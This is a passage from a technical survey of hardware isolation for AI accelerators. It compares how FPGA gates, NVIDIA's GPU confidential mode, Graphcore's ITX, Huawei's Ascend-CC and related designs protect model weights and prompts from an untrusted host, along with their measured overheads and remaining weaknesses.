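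These results are relevant to two earlier designs, ShEF and Salus. Zhao and colleagues describe no counter for register messages in ShEF. Salus has one, but Zou and colleagues don't specify whether it allows gaps. El-Hadedy modelled the published rules and did not attack either system.

WADJET is a gate in the FPGA that accepts only complete jobs. A trusted "authority", which in the prototype is a separate board, encrypts the 12 writes together with a sequence number and computes one tag for the whole job. It uses Ascon, a cipher that NIST has standardised for small devices. The gate then works as follows:

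1. The host copies the encrypted job into the gate, which is its only route to the accelerator's registers.
2. The gate decrypts the job into a separate "quarantine" buffer and checks the tag.
3. It checks that the sequence number is higher than that of any job it has accepted.
4. It records the new number before it releases anything, so nobody can run the same job again, even if something fails halfway.
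5. It writes the 12 values to the accelerator itself, with the start signal last.

El-Hadedy built the gate on a small Arm/FPGA chip and ran SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. One pass through the model takes 210 jobs. Over 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It released none of 12,600 altered jobs and none of 2,100 repeated ones, and it accepted a new approved job after every rejection. He also used a proof tool to verify the job-release logic for every possible sequence of inputs, assuming that the cipher works correctly. To check that the proof would catch errors, he added 12 faults to the design, and the proof failed each time.

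The gate used 3,965 LUTs and no blocks of on-chip memory. By El-Hadedy's count, the smallest ShEF Shield, which protects only registers, needs 12,423 LUTs. Starting a job took 13 microseconds instead of 3, which added between 0.5% and 1.4% to the accelerator's running time. These figures exclude the time the authority needs to prepare and deliver a job, which he did not measure.

The gate's overhead is low partly because it protects so little. It doesn't encrypt the weights or prompts in memory, so the host can read them, or replace them before an approved job starts. El-Hadedy suggests combining it with a design such as ShEF. The gate also loses its key and sequence number when the FPGA resets, and on this chip software can trigger a reset or load a different design. A product would have to reserve those controls for TrustZone's secure world, so it would still depend on some trusted software.

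### Fitting the firewall to the workload without weakening it

A tailored firewall can be faster and easier to repair. In ShEF's storage test, better settings cut the overhead from 298% to 20%. Because the firewall is part of a bitstream, a developer can also replace a weak cipher or fix a bug on chips already in use, which is much harder when a manufacturer has built the firewall into silicon.

Settings that save time can also remove protection. If a developer turns off replay protection for a region of weights and a later version of the accelerator stores intermediate results there, the host can replace them with old data whose tag is still valid. The counters used for replay protection can also be too small. DNNWeaver's intermediate results take up about 1 MB, or 16,384 chunks of 64 bytes. Zhao and colleagues set aside 16 KB for the counters, or one byte per chunk. A one-byte counter returns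 to an old value after 256 writes. That may be enough for a short run of LeNet, but an accelerator that ran for hours under one key would need larger counters.

Such mistakes are hard to notice because the accelerator still gives correct answers. Attestation doesn't reveal them either, because it proves that the FPGA has loaded the bitstream the vendor approved, including any wrong settings the vendor chose. In ShEF, the bitstream is also encrypted, so the hospital or bank that supplies the data can't inspect the settings.

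Nobody has measured how often developers make these mistakes, but developers have few complete designs from research to copy. Of the 27 studies that Perkins and colleagues examined, 24 addressed a particular application or feature. Only two presented a general framework, and both are built around RISC-V processors, not AI accelerators. The survey covered only open-source designs from two databases, so it may have missed commercial products.

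Several designs reduce the risk by limiting what the developer has to decide. Armanuzzaman and Zhao provide a tool that generates the hardware and its connections from a list of what the application needs, partly to prevent configuration errors. In Salus, every customer uses the same secure manager, though developers still have to protect bulk data themselves. WADJET leaves the developer the least to decide. Its proof covers any job of 1 to 32 register writes, so a developer can put the same gate in front of a different accelerator and change only the list of writes that the authority approves.

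The Shield could similarly turn on replay protection in every region unless the developer shows that the accelerator never writes there. The counters for a small network's weights would fit on the chip, but those for the 80 GB model in the earlier examples would need more than three times the F1 chip's on-chip memory. With a large model, the developer would therefore have to rely on the exception, and someone else would need to check that it applies.

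## The firewall in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

Only the manufacturer can build a firewall into a GPU, whereas a customer can add one to an FPGA. The forerunner of NVIDIA's firewall is Graviton, a 2018 design by Volos and colleagues. It put the isolation in the GPU's command processor and left the driver on the untrusted host. Because NVIDIA's hardware is closed to outsiders, Volos and colleagues could test the idea only by emulation (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

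NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode. Its driver, a large piece of trusted software, runs inside the customer's confidential VM, and the firewall blocks access from the rest of the host. NVIDIA opened the mode to early users in July 2023 and later made it generally available with CUDA 12.4.

### Switching on confidential mode

The server's operator, not the customer, sets the GPU's confidential-computing mode. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes three modes: off, on and developer. The operator can change the mode over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for managing the server remotely. A memory chip on the card stores the choice, which takes effect at the next reset.

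During the reset, a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it. The firmware also clears the registers and the small on-chip memories, and sets up the firewall.

Confidential mode also restricts debugging and monitoring interfaces that an attacker could use. The GPU turns off its JTAG port, which engineers use to debug chips, and reports only the card's general health to the BMC. It also turns off its performance counters, because they could help an attacker work out what a program is doing. Developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, because developers need them to find slow code. An operator could choose developer mode without telling the customer, but the attestation report shows the setting.

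When no program needs the GPU, the driver normally shuts down its connection, which in confidential mode destroys the session keys. The driver and GPU cannot establish new keys until a reset has wiped the GPU. Nertney therefore tells developers to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded. A few programs also need changes because one CUDA function gives the GPU direct access to ordinary memory inside the VM, which the CPU blocks in confidential mode.

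The CPU must also protect the VM. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV as the minimum. They recommend the newer SEV-SNP on AMD processors because it also protects the VM's memory from tampering. In 2023, Nertney listed SEV-SNP as a requirement.

### What the firewall closes

The PCIe firewall restricts the host's access through the BAR windows. On BAR0, a circuit called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the control registers but leaves a few open so that the operator can manage the card. Another window, BAR1 or BAR2 depending on the model, gives the host access to the GPU's memory. The firewall blocks access through this window to the compute protected region (CPR), which holds the customer's code and data in plaintext. Gu and colleagues give the example of a CPR that takes up 90% of the GPU's memory. The host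 can still reach the rest, so sensitive data must never be there in plaintext.

GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The host may have full control of another GPU in the same server, so a second firewall blocks access to the CPR over NVLink.

The firewall must keep outsiders out and also stop engines inside the GPU from copying plaintext out. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU might write a user's prompt into unprotected memory, where the host could read it. To prevent this, the GPU's memory management unit stops a compute engine that has accessed the compute protected region (CPR) from reaching memory outside the region. Any attempt causes a fault.

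NVIDIA adapted this rule from its copy protection for films. In that scheme, no engine that reads decoded video can write outside a protected region, except the display engine, which sends the picture to the screen. NVIDIA first tried the method for confidential computing on its Ampere GPUs, the generation before the H100. It kept data secret but did not hide the program's code or protect the code and data from tampering.

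On the H100, copy engines move data across the CPR boundary only in encrypted form. They can copy plaintext between two locations if both are inside the CPR or both are outside it. Only the confidential VM shares the copy engine's keys, so if a program sends a prompt out of the CPR through a copy engine, the VM can read it but the host cannot.

### A scan of the registers

NVIDIA does not publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the decoupler hides the right ones. Gu and colleagues made a rough measurement by acting as a hostile host. Their program read all 16 MB of BAR0 on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. It read four bytes at a time, which took 4,194,304 reads per GPU.

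| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Any other value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |

In normal mode, about 333,000 reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. Confidential mode reduced that number by more than 99%. It also replaced nearly all the error codes with zeros, which makes an attacker's work harder because a zero may come from a hidden register, an address with no register, or a register that really contains zero.

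The scan is good evidence that the host can read much less in confidential mode. However, the program did not test writes, and changing a setting could do more harm than reading one. A register that returns zero might still accept a new value, so neither an attacker nor an auditor can tell from the scan which registers the host can write.

The number 1,042 is also a poor measure of risk, because most of these addresses could hold harmless facts about the card, or a few could change with the workload and reveal something about it. Repeating the scan while the GPU ran known programs would show which values change. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the open registers do and why the operator needs them.

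The scan covered only BAR0. It did not test the block on the memory window, the NVLink firewall or the restrictions on the BMC.

### Six routes between the VM and the GPU

In normal mode, the driver can write directly into the GPU's memory, and the GPU can read directly from the server's. Confidential mode blocks both, even for the customer's own driver. NVIDIA therefore had to reroute every command queue, signal and buffer between the driver and the GPU through shared memory. It also had to decide what to encrypt in each case, and Gu and colleagues warn that this makes it easier to leave something unprotected.

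They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and identified six data paths on the H100:

| Data path | What it carries | GPU engines | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor (GSP) | Management commands and replies | GSP | Confirmed |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small pieces of driver data | GSP | Potential, low risk |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | GSP | Potential, low risk |
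| Unified virtual memory | Commands that move data and update page tables | Secure processor (SEC2), copy engines | Confirmed |
| Memory wiping | Commands that erase freed memory | SEC2 | Confirmed |
| CUDA | Programs, weights, prompts and results | SEC2, copy engines | Unknown |

"Confirmed" means the researchers established a leak or a loss of integrity somewhere on the path. None of the leaks they describe exposes a model's weights or a user's prompt. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not include a reply.

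### Commands, small transfers and fault reports

The driver sends commands to the GSP through queues in shared memory, and the GSP sends back replies and event notices the same way. Gu and colleagues intercepted this traffic and interpreted it using NVIDIA's development kit, which defines 1,588 command types.

Encryption covers the contents of each message but not the message headers, the queue headers or a table of the queues' addresses. A host that reads these can see when the driver sends commands and when the GSP responds. Each message header also gives the number of queue slots the message occupies. For messages longer than one slot, the host can use this number to identify the type of command with high accuracy.

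The host can also change this metadata. It can't forge a command, because the contents have a tag, but altering the queue positions could cause the GSP to skip, repeat or reorder commands. The sequence number in each header might help the GSP detect some of these changes. Gu and colleagues judge that the leak may weaken confidentiality and that the changes may partly undermine integrity, though they don't report testing the changes. They recommend encrypting the metadata of both queues as well as the messages.

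The driver also uses the GSP to move small amounts of data in and out of the CPR. It sends the request as an encrypted command, and the data passes through a staging buffer under separate keys. Over the life of one VM, the researchers recorded 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes), each between 8 and 4,096 bytes. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took similar times, because most of the delay came from the command itself. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so a host that watched the command queue might be able to use this timing leak to tell large transfers from small ones.

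Gu and colleagues suggest making every command take the same time or adding random delays. Constant timing would make small transfers take as long as large ones. It is unclear how much an attacker would gain, since model weights normally travel through the copy engines instead. The researchers measured timing inside the VM's driver, and a host timing the messages from outside might get less precise results.

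Fault reports have a similar minor leak. When a program uses an invalid address, the GPU records a memory fault. In normal mode, it writes the report to a buffer the driver can read. In confidential mode, that buffer is in the CPR, so the GSP encrypts each report and copies it to another buffer in shared memory. The driver checks the report's tag before using it. A flag that marks the report as valid remains readable, but the tag covers it too, so the driver can detect any change the host makes to it.

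The host can still see a pointer that advances with each new fault report. NVIDIA exposes this pointer through BAR0, in registers originally meant for counting memory accesses, so at least one register still open to the host has a known purpose. The host can tell from it when faults happen but not what caused them. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are infrequent, and they recommend no specific change. Faults may be more common in programs that let the driver move data automatically, since the driver handles page faults as part of that process.

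### Starting work inside the protected region

Unified virtual memory (UVM) gives the CPU and GPU a shared set of addresses and moves data between them automatically. The UVM driver queues commands for the copy engines, for example to copy a page or update a page table. In confidential mode, the queue should be in the CPR, where the host can't alter it. But the driver can't write to the CPR, and the copy engines that can write there need commands before they can do so.

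SEC2 breaks this circle because it accepts signed commands from shared memory. The whole process has two phases. The first happens once:

1. The driver writes a set of standard commands for SEC2 into shared memory and signs them. It doesn't encrypt them, because they contain no secrets.
2. SEC2 checks the signatures and sets up 16 "launch channels" in the CPR, enough for the largest number of jobs that the driver can submit at once. Each has a partner channel that tracks its progress.

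The second phase repeats for every job:

1. The driver picks a launch channel. It encrypts the job, together with a short program for launching it, and puts both in shared memory.
2. The launch channel runs a fixed command that decrypts the launch program into the CPR.
3. The launch program decrypts the job, places it in a queue inside the CPR and starts it on another copy engine.
4. The partner channel returns the launch channel to its fixed command, ready for the next job.
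5. The channels write encrypted completion signals to shared memory, and the driver reads them to follow the job's progress.

The host therefore sees only ciphertext for the commands that contain memory addresses and operations. SEC2's own queue is the weak point, because the driver signs the commands but nothing protects the queue entries that point to them or the signals that report completion. An attacker could try to direct SEC2 to different commands, but SEC2 would reject any that had been altered. Gu and colleagues therefore expect such tampering to cause only denial of service, which the threat model excludes. They make no separate recommendation for UVM, but would like NVIDIA to protect metadata more widely.

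### Wiping freed memory

SEC2 also wipes GPU memory that the driver has freed. The driver signs the wipe commands, but SEC2 has no way to protect its reply, so the host can alter the signal that a wipe has finished.

A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that still contains old data. The damage would probably be limited, because each GPU belongs to one VM, so the leftover data would come from the same customer. The reset between customers also wipes the whole GPU. But if a customer runs programs for several users in one VM, one user's data could leak to another.

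Gu and colleagues want stronger protection for this path and an explanation from NVIDIA of why SEC2 lacks encryption. NVIDIA had already improved the path by the time of the study by giving wipe commands their own signing key in the latest driver the researchers examined. Earlier drivers signed them with the same key as other kernel commands for SEC2. The latest driver also created an encryption key for wiping but never used it. The researchers suspect NVIDIA may eventually use this key to hide the wipe commands from the host.

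### What CUDA does with the model

The CUDA path matters most to a customer because it carries the model, the prompts and the answers. Outsiders also understand it least, because NVIDIA does not publish the source code of the CUDA runtime and user-level driver.

Gu and colleagues wrote a test program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and ran a computation. They also replaced the encryption library that CUDA uses with a modified copy, so that they could watch each cryptographic operation. CUDA obtained two groups of keys from the kernel driver, one for the copy engines and one for SEC2. From this and their knowledge of CUDA, they worked out how NVIDIA would need to protect five kinds of data:

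| Data | Likely protection in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Weights, prompts and other user data | Encrypted transfer by a copy engine |
| Compiled program code | Encrypted transfer by a copy engine |
| Arguments, such as numbers and memory addresses passed to the program | Encrypted in shared memory; a GPU engine, perhaps SEC2, fetches and checks them |
| Launch description, such as the size of the job and the location of its code | The same as for arguments |
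| Command queues | In the CPR, or encrypted in shared memory |

The evidence is strongest for user data, because other researchers have also observed CUDA encrypting bulk transfers. Gu and colleagues make clear that the rest of the table is informed speculation, and they rate the confidentiality and integrity of this path as unknown.

A program's launch description and arguments are smaller than the weights but deserve as much attention. The launch description gives the dimensions of a computation, so anyone able to read it could get clues about the model's structure. The arguments include the addresses of the data, so a host that could alter them might make the program compute on the wrong input. NVIDIA has good reason to protect both, but customers currently have to rely on the company's claim that it does.

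### Systems with several GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split them across several GPUs that exchange intermediate results over NVLink. In an H100 server with eight GPUs, this traffic passes through four NVSwitch chips, each connected to every GPU.

NVIDIA originally planned to encrypt transfers between H100 GPUs. In the design Nertney described in 2023, the GPUs treat the link between them as untrusted. The sending GPU encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer in unprotected GPU memory. The receiving GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own compute protected region (CPR). Each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, and the extra work slows the link. The first software releases omitted this feature and allowed only one GPU per confidential VM.

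NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server to a single confidential VM. It requires CUDA 12.8 or later, and Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that it works only on air-cooled HGX servers, NVIDIA's eight-GPU design, with Hopper GPUs. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs remains encrypted, but NVIDIA dropped encryption of the NVLink traffic between GPUs to improve performance. It also extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs.

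Assigning the whole group to one VM keeps other customers' GPUs off the same switches. However, Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can intercept traffic on the links or inside a switch may still be able to read or alter the data that GPUs exchange. For a model split across eight GPUs, this data includes intermediate results computed from users' prompts, and possibly weights if the software copies them from one GPU to another.

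How much this risk matters depends on who has physical access to the hardware. A cloud customer may accept it if the provider guards its data centre well and the main concern is a remote attacker or a rogue administrator. A developer who sells a server with a valuable model inside can't rely on such guarding, because the buyer has physical access to the server.

This exception is easy to miss in NVIDIA's documents. In 2023, Nertney named both PCIe and NVLink as connections that an attacker might tap. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only PCIe in the corresponding passage. They still say that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it, although their description of Protected PCIe in the same document shows that NVLink traffic on Hopper is not encrypted.

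Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, restores the encryption:

| Mode | GPUs per confidential VM | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | 1 | Encrypted | No traffic |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | 8 | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Multi-GPU, Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

As of August 2025, a confidential VM could use at most eight Blackwell GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. A model that needed more would have to run across several VMs, with its software protecting the traffic between them. All of these modes assign whole GPUs to a VM. Nertney's 2023 plans included giving a VM only part of an H100, which would make confidential mode cheaper for small models, but the 2025 document does not list that option among the supported modes.

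The evidence for Blackwell's NVLink encryption comes from NVIDIA's own description. Gu and colleagues ran their register scan and studied the six data paths on the H100, but did not test encrypted traffic between GPUs on either generation.

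## Firewalls in AI chips (ASICs)

A GPU's driver keeps sending new commands while a program runs, and NVIDIA's firewall has to protect all of them. Chips built only for neural networks (NPUs), such as Google's TPU and Graphcore's IPU, can avoid much of this traffic because a neural network usually performs the same operations in the same order for every input. A compiler can therefore work out most of the memory accesses before the run.

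When the program is fixed, the firewall can check the whole list of operations once, rather than each command as it arrives. It can also predict when the chip will write each piece of memory, so it needs very few version counters to detect old data. The benefit to a design depends on how much its compiler fixes in advance.

### ITX: a chip that closes itself to the host

Graphcore's IPU has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, for a total of about 900 MB on the chip. The compiler divides the neural network among the cores and plans when each one computes, exchanges data with other cores or reads from the host. In the configuration that Graphcore and Microsoft tested, the IPU has no off-chip memory of its own that would need encryption.

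Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe how the ITX extension protects a job. The CCU, the separate microcontroller that holds the board's keys, manages each step:

1. The CCU waits until no reads or writes are in progress between the host and the IPU. It then switches the IPU into "trusted mode", in which the host can no longer reach the configuration registers or the cores' memory.
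2. It erases that memory and records the register settings for the attestation report. The model and data owners check the report and send their keys.
3. It puts the first keys into encryption engines on the IPU and a small bootloader into every core.
4. Each core fetches its own part of the program from host memory. The engines check and decrypt it on the way in.
5. The CCU loads the data keys and starts the main program, which reads training data and writes results through the same engines.
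6. At the end, the CCU erases the cores' memory, disables the keys and resets the IPU to normal mode.

The host can force a hard reset at any time, and an ordinary reset leaves the cores' memory intact. The board's control microcontroller therefore erases the memory before it reopens the link to the host.

The four encryption engines sit just inside the chip's PCIe connection, two for each direction. Each handles 16 GB/s, so together they can keep up with the link. Data travels in frames of up to 1,024 bytes, including a 16-byte IV and a 16-byte tag, so encryption adds at least 3.2% to the amount of data.

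The engine checks only the tag, so the program on the core has to check the IV. Suppose a core requests frame 7 of the training data and the host delivers frame 8. Frame 8 is genuine, so its tag passes, but its IV contains the frame number. The program was compiled to read frame 7 next, so it raises a security exception. Because the numbering is tied to the data rather than to a session, a hospital could encrypt its records once and use them to train several models.

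Each engine holds up to 16 keys, so several owners' data can pass through it at once. It picks the key based on which group of cores sent the request, then checks that the address lies in the region assigned to that key. Vaswani and colleagues also reserve one region for public data, which bypasses encryption. The compiler must never put private data there, which is one reason users have to trust the compiler.

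When a job needs more than 16 keys, the compiler schedules points at which the CCU swaps keys, and the host's untrusted software requests each swap. If a request comes at the wrong time, decryption fails and the job stops, but nothing leaks.

The fixed schedule also limits what the host can learn from timing. The chip exchanges data with the host at set intervals, so an observer can time a batch but not its individual layers.

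### What ITX cost in tests

Graphcore included ITX in a 7-nanometre chip, where it takes up less than 1% of the area. Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a development board with one IPU at a reduced clock speed of 900 MHz. They trained three versions of ResNet on 32 × 32-pixel images.

| Network | Images per second without ITX | Images per second with ITX | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% |
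| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% |

The reported overhead of less than 5% applies only to the largest network. However, about 96% of the extra time went on starting and ending the protected session, and the rest on encryption while the job ran. Training ResNet-110 took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, and a delay of half a minute would be negligible in a job lasting days. The protected IPU was also 13 to 17 times as fast as a protected 48-core virtual machine on an AMD server.

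The results provide little evidence about large models because the prototype used only one IPU. The links between IPUs carry plaintext, so an attacker with a probe on the board could read data from a model split across several chips. The compiler also put everything in a single key region, so the tests did not test the separation between owners' data. Vaswani and colleagues checked that the hardware meets its specification but left attempts to break it for later work.

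ITX also does not guarantee that a job resumes from its latest checkpoint, because the board has no trusted permanent storage for recording which checkpoint is newest. The prototype could not yet resume a protected job at all.

Answering users' prompts is harder for ITX than training. If the users are few and known in advance, each can have a key in the engines. A public chatbot would need a trusted server in front of the IPU to collect the requests and re-encrypt them under a small number of keys.

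### Ascend-CC and GuardAIn: closing the memory when the run starts

Huawei's Ascend 910A has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which the host can normally read and write. Ascend-CC, the 2024 design by Dhar and colleagues, blocks the host's access to that memory when a run starts. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a later version of the design, reports the same inference results and adds tests of training.

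Every PCIe transfer between the host and the NPU passes through an IOMMU on the NPU, and only the NPU's own control processor can program it. One request works as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and prompt into the NPU's memory and sends a command to run the model.
2. The NPU's task scheduler has the control processor remove the host's access to the model, the prompt and the working memory.
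3. Once the control processor confirms this, the scheduler checks the list of tasks.
4. Four general-purpose cores on the NPU check and decrypt the model and the prompt where they are.
5. The AI cores run the model.
6. The general-purpose cores encrypt the answer with the data owner's key. The NPU erases the prompt, then lets the host read the encrypted answer and load the next prompt.

Unlike NVIDIA's protected region, which is closed to the host from the start, the NPU's memory is open to the host until the run begins. This is safe because the memory holds only ciphertext until then. If the host interrupts the process between steps 2 and 3, the scheduler never receives the confirmation and nothing is decrypted. After decryption, the model stays in plaintext and out of the host's reach until the session ends, when the NPU erases it.

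The host still chooses each buffer's address, so it could place the output buffer over the weights and read them when that memory reopens to the host. The control processor therefore refuses any output buffer that overlaps memory already in use. It also blocks debugging commands, which could otherwise read memory directly.

### Protecting the order of tasks

The host also supplies the list of tasks. It could add a task that copies some of the weights into the answer, and a dishonest data owner could then decrypt them.

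Suppose a model consists of three programs. A copies in two matrices, B multiplies them and C copies out the result. The host loads the programs at addresses 10, 20 and 30, and queues three tasks that point to those addresses in that order. GuardAIn checks the job with the same two authentication codes as Ascend-CC, one for the list of addresses and one for the programs in order.

If the host queues the tasks as 20, 10, 30, the first code no longer matches. If it keeps the addresses but loads B at address 10 and A at address 20, the first code still matches, and each program still has a genuine tag. But the NPU then decrypts the programs in the order B, A, C, so the second code it computes from them does not match. Either check alone would miss one of these attacks.

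The two codes cover the programs and their addresses. Each task also contains the addresses of its input data and working memory, and it is less clear what in the protocol would stop the host from pointing a genuine program at the wrong input. El-Hadedy's tests on an FPGA showed that mixing genuine addresses and settings can be enough to corrupt a job.

The host can also see the model's layer structure, because the host's software needs that structure to build the task list. The model owner can give the layers meaningless names, but the sequence of tasks remains visible.

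Training has a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how to change the weights, and a weight update. GuardAIn checks all three as one list, so the developer has to compile them together in advance.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) lets the host issue instructions in any order. No order can reveal a secret, because no instruction outputs plaintext. A hostile host can make the accelerator compute incorrect results, but they leave the chip encrypted with the user's key. The network's structure is public in this design too.

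Vaswani and colleagues object that GuardNN does not guarantee correct results, since an attacker who controls the CPU can tamper with the schedule. An optional mode partly addresses this by having the accelerator hash the input, the weights and every instruction, and sign the hashes together with the output. The host can still run the wrong schedule, which GuardAIn would not start, but a user who knows the right one can detect the change afterwards.

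### What the Huawei design cost

Dhar and colleagues ran language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on an Ascend 910A, one request at a time.

| Test | Extra time |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters, 50-token input | 16.03% |
| GPT-Neo, 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Llama models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Generally below 0.1% |
| Training a 162-million-parameter language model | 0.16% |
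| Training ResNet-152 | 0.0003% |

These figures are low because very little data crosses the boundary during a run. Once the model is loaded, the NPU only decrypts a prompt and encrypts an answer, while the weights stay in its memory in plaintext. The table therefore shows the overhead of protecting the link and blocking outside access to the memory, but not the overhead of encrypting the memory.

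The overhead is larger when loading a model. For GPT-Neo, closing off the memory, checking the tasks and decrypting the model took about 0.17 seconds, which made loading 50% to 71% slower. Removing the host's access to a 7-billion-parameter model took about 7 seconds with 4 KB pages, but would take about 15 microseconds per page with 1 GB pages.

GuardAIn supports one customer and one NPU at a time. If two customers shared a model, its owner could conspire with one of them and have the model's programs copy the other customer's data into the conspiring customer's answer. Splitting a model across NPUs would be slow without encryption hardware, which the chip lacks. The link between two Ascend 910A chips carries 60 GB/s, but the general-purpose cores encrypt at most 6.1 GB/s, and only about 1.6 GB/s when the data exceeds their cache. The single-NPU limit excludes many of the models that owners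 most want to protect, since a 70-billion-parameter model does not fit on one chip.

### Fewer counters for memory outside the chip

ITX keeps the model in on-chip memory, and GuardAIn trusts the NPU's high-bandwidth memory. But an accelerator that uses ordinary external memory chips must encrypt the data it stores there and protect it from replay. *MgX* (Hua, Umar et al., 2020) uses the program's predictability to eliminate most of the counters this normally requires.

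Suppose an NPU writes 1 MB of output from one layer in 16 pieces of 64 KB, usually called tiles. Intel's SGX keeps a 7-byte counter for every 64-byte block, because a CPU may write any block at any time. At that rate, one tile would need 1,024 counters, or 7 KB. But the NPU writes each block of the tile once, so all 1,024 counters would always have the same value, and a single counter can replace them. The blocks still get different keystreams because the encryption also uses each block's address.

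MgX goes further by computing version numbers on the chip instead of storing them. The NPU writes every tile of a layer once per input, so the whole layer can share one version number. For layer 3 of the 41st input, the version is "41, 3", and the chip computes it again when layer 4 reads the data. For the next input, layer 3's version is "42, 3", so a block left over from the previous input fails the check.

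| For 1 MB of layer output | Counter per 64-byte block | Counter per tile | MgX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of counters | 16,384 | 16 | None for the layer |
| Storage for counters | 112 KB | 112 bytes | Two registers for the whole chip |
| Merkle tree | Needed | Not needed if the counters fit on the chip | Not needed |

One register counts inputs, and the other counts changes to the weights. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, a network of fewer than 256 layers can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before the chip needs a new key.

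The tags still take up memory, so GuardNN computes only one per 512 bytes, the amount its underlying accelerator writes at a time.

The method is safe only if each write to an address uses a version number not yet used at that address. Some accelerators store a layer's partial results and overwrite them later, and each of those writes needs its own number. If a designer overlooked one, the accelerator would repeat a keystream but still give correct answers. Skipping writes is harmless, so the method also works for networks that skip unnecessary calculations as they run.

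TNPU uses one counter for each tensor, an array such as a layer's weights or outputs. In NPU designs of this kind, the compiler identifies the tensors (Lee et al., 2025). Lee et al. argue that chips combining several types of processor need a wider choice of sizes for the memory each counter covers, because each type reads a different amount of memory at a time.

In simulations by Hua and colleagues, MgX slowed a neural network accelerator by less than 1%, compared with 20% to 30% for a CPU-style scheme. They also built an FPGA prototype of GuardNN, which ran four image-recognition networks at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. A fourth AES engine would reduce that to 1.9%. But the prototype only encrypts data and doesn't compute tags, which caused most of the delay in ShEF's tests on FPGAs. The 3.1% figure may therefore leave out the larger part of the slowdown. Hua and colleagues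 tested tags only in simulation, and none of their test networks generates text as a chatbot does.

### Keeping tasks apart inside the chip

Data inside an NPU is in plaintext even when all outside memory is encrypted. It sits in the scratchpad, a fast on-chip memory that software manages directly, and travels between cores over an internal network. A second task running on the same NPU may read the first task's data from the scratchpad or receive it through a misdirected transfer.

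ITX and GuardAIn avoid this problem by giving the whole chip to one job and erasing its memory afterwards. That wastes capacity on a phone, where the NPU is part of the main processor and several apps may need it for brief tasks. sNPU, which is designed for such integrated NPUs, labels scratchpad data as belonging to the secure or normal world and stops a task in one world from reading the other's data. A core also checks the sender's identity before accepting a transfer over the internal network.

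This approach requires changes to the chip's internal network and a trusted monitor on the host processor, as Dhar and colleagues note in their comparison of designs. sNPU's developers tested it on an FPGA.

The evidence for the main designs comes from very different test systems:

| Design | Tested on | Where the model is in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| ITX | Purpose-built silicon on a development board | On the chip |
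| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn | Commercial chip with modified firmware | On the chip and in the NPU's high-bandwidth memory |
| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA | On the chip |
| GuardNN with integrity checks | Simulation | On the chip |
| MgX | Simulation | On the chip |

No design in the table has shown on real silicon that it can encrypt and authenticate an accelerator's outside memory at low cost.

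### The cloud companies' own chips

Google has published more about why it isolates its TPUs than about how. In its Private AI Compute service, CPU workloads run inside AMD's hardware TEE, but Google promises only properties "comparable to a typical TEE" for the TPUs. Google calls the technology Titanium Intelligence Enclaves in its announcement of the service, *Private AI Compute*. The service keeps users' data only as long as needed to handle a request, according to InfoQ (2025).

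"Comparable to a TEE" could mean a hardware firewall on the TPU, as in ITX, or host software that Google has locked down so that administrators cannot reach the TPU. The difference matters to customers worried about a compromised host or a probe on the PCIe link.

Google Cloud runs Apple's Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs, but this is weak evidence about the TPU because Apple may have had other reasons to choose GPUs.

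Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, Trainium and Maia, for their own clouds. To compare any of these chips with ITX or NVIDIA's GPUs, a customer would need to know which registers and memory the host can reach, where encryption starts and ends, and whether the links between chips carry plaintext.

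## Filters placed between the host and an unmodified accelerator

Graphcore's ITX needed new silicon and Huawei's Ascend-CC needed new firmware, but most accelerators now in use will get neither. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) reports that cost keeps most cloud providers on chips without a confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's A100. To protect such a chip, designers have to put the filter outside it, on the PCIe path from the host.

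An A100 has no hardware to decrypt data as it arrives, so either something in front of the chip has to decrypt it or a program on the chip has to do so afterwards. Designers have put the filter in the processor's PCIe root complex, in a PCIe switch, or on a separate board in front of the device.

### HIX: locking the route to the GPU

HIX, by Jang and colleagues, uses an ordinary GPU but changes the host's processor. It moves the GPU driver out of the operating system into an SGX enclave and gives that enclave sole control of the GPU:

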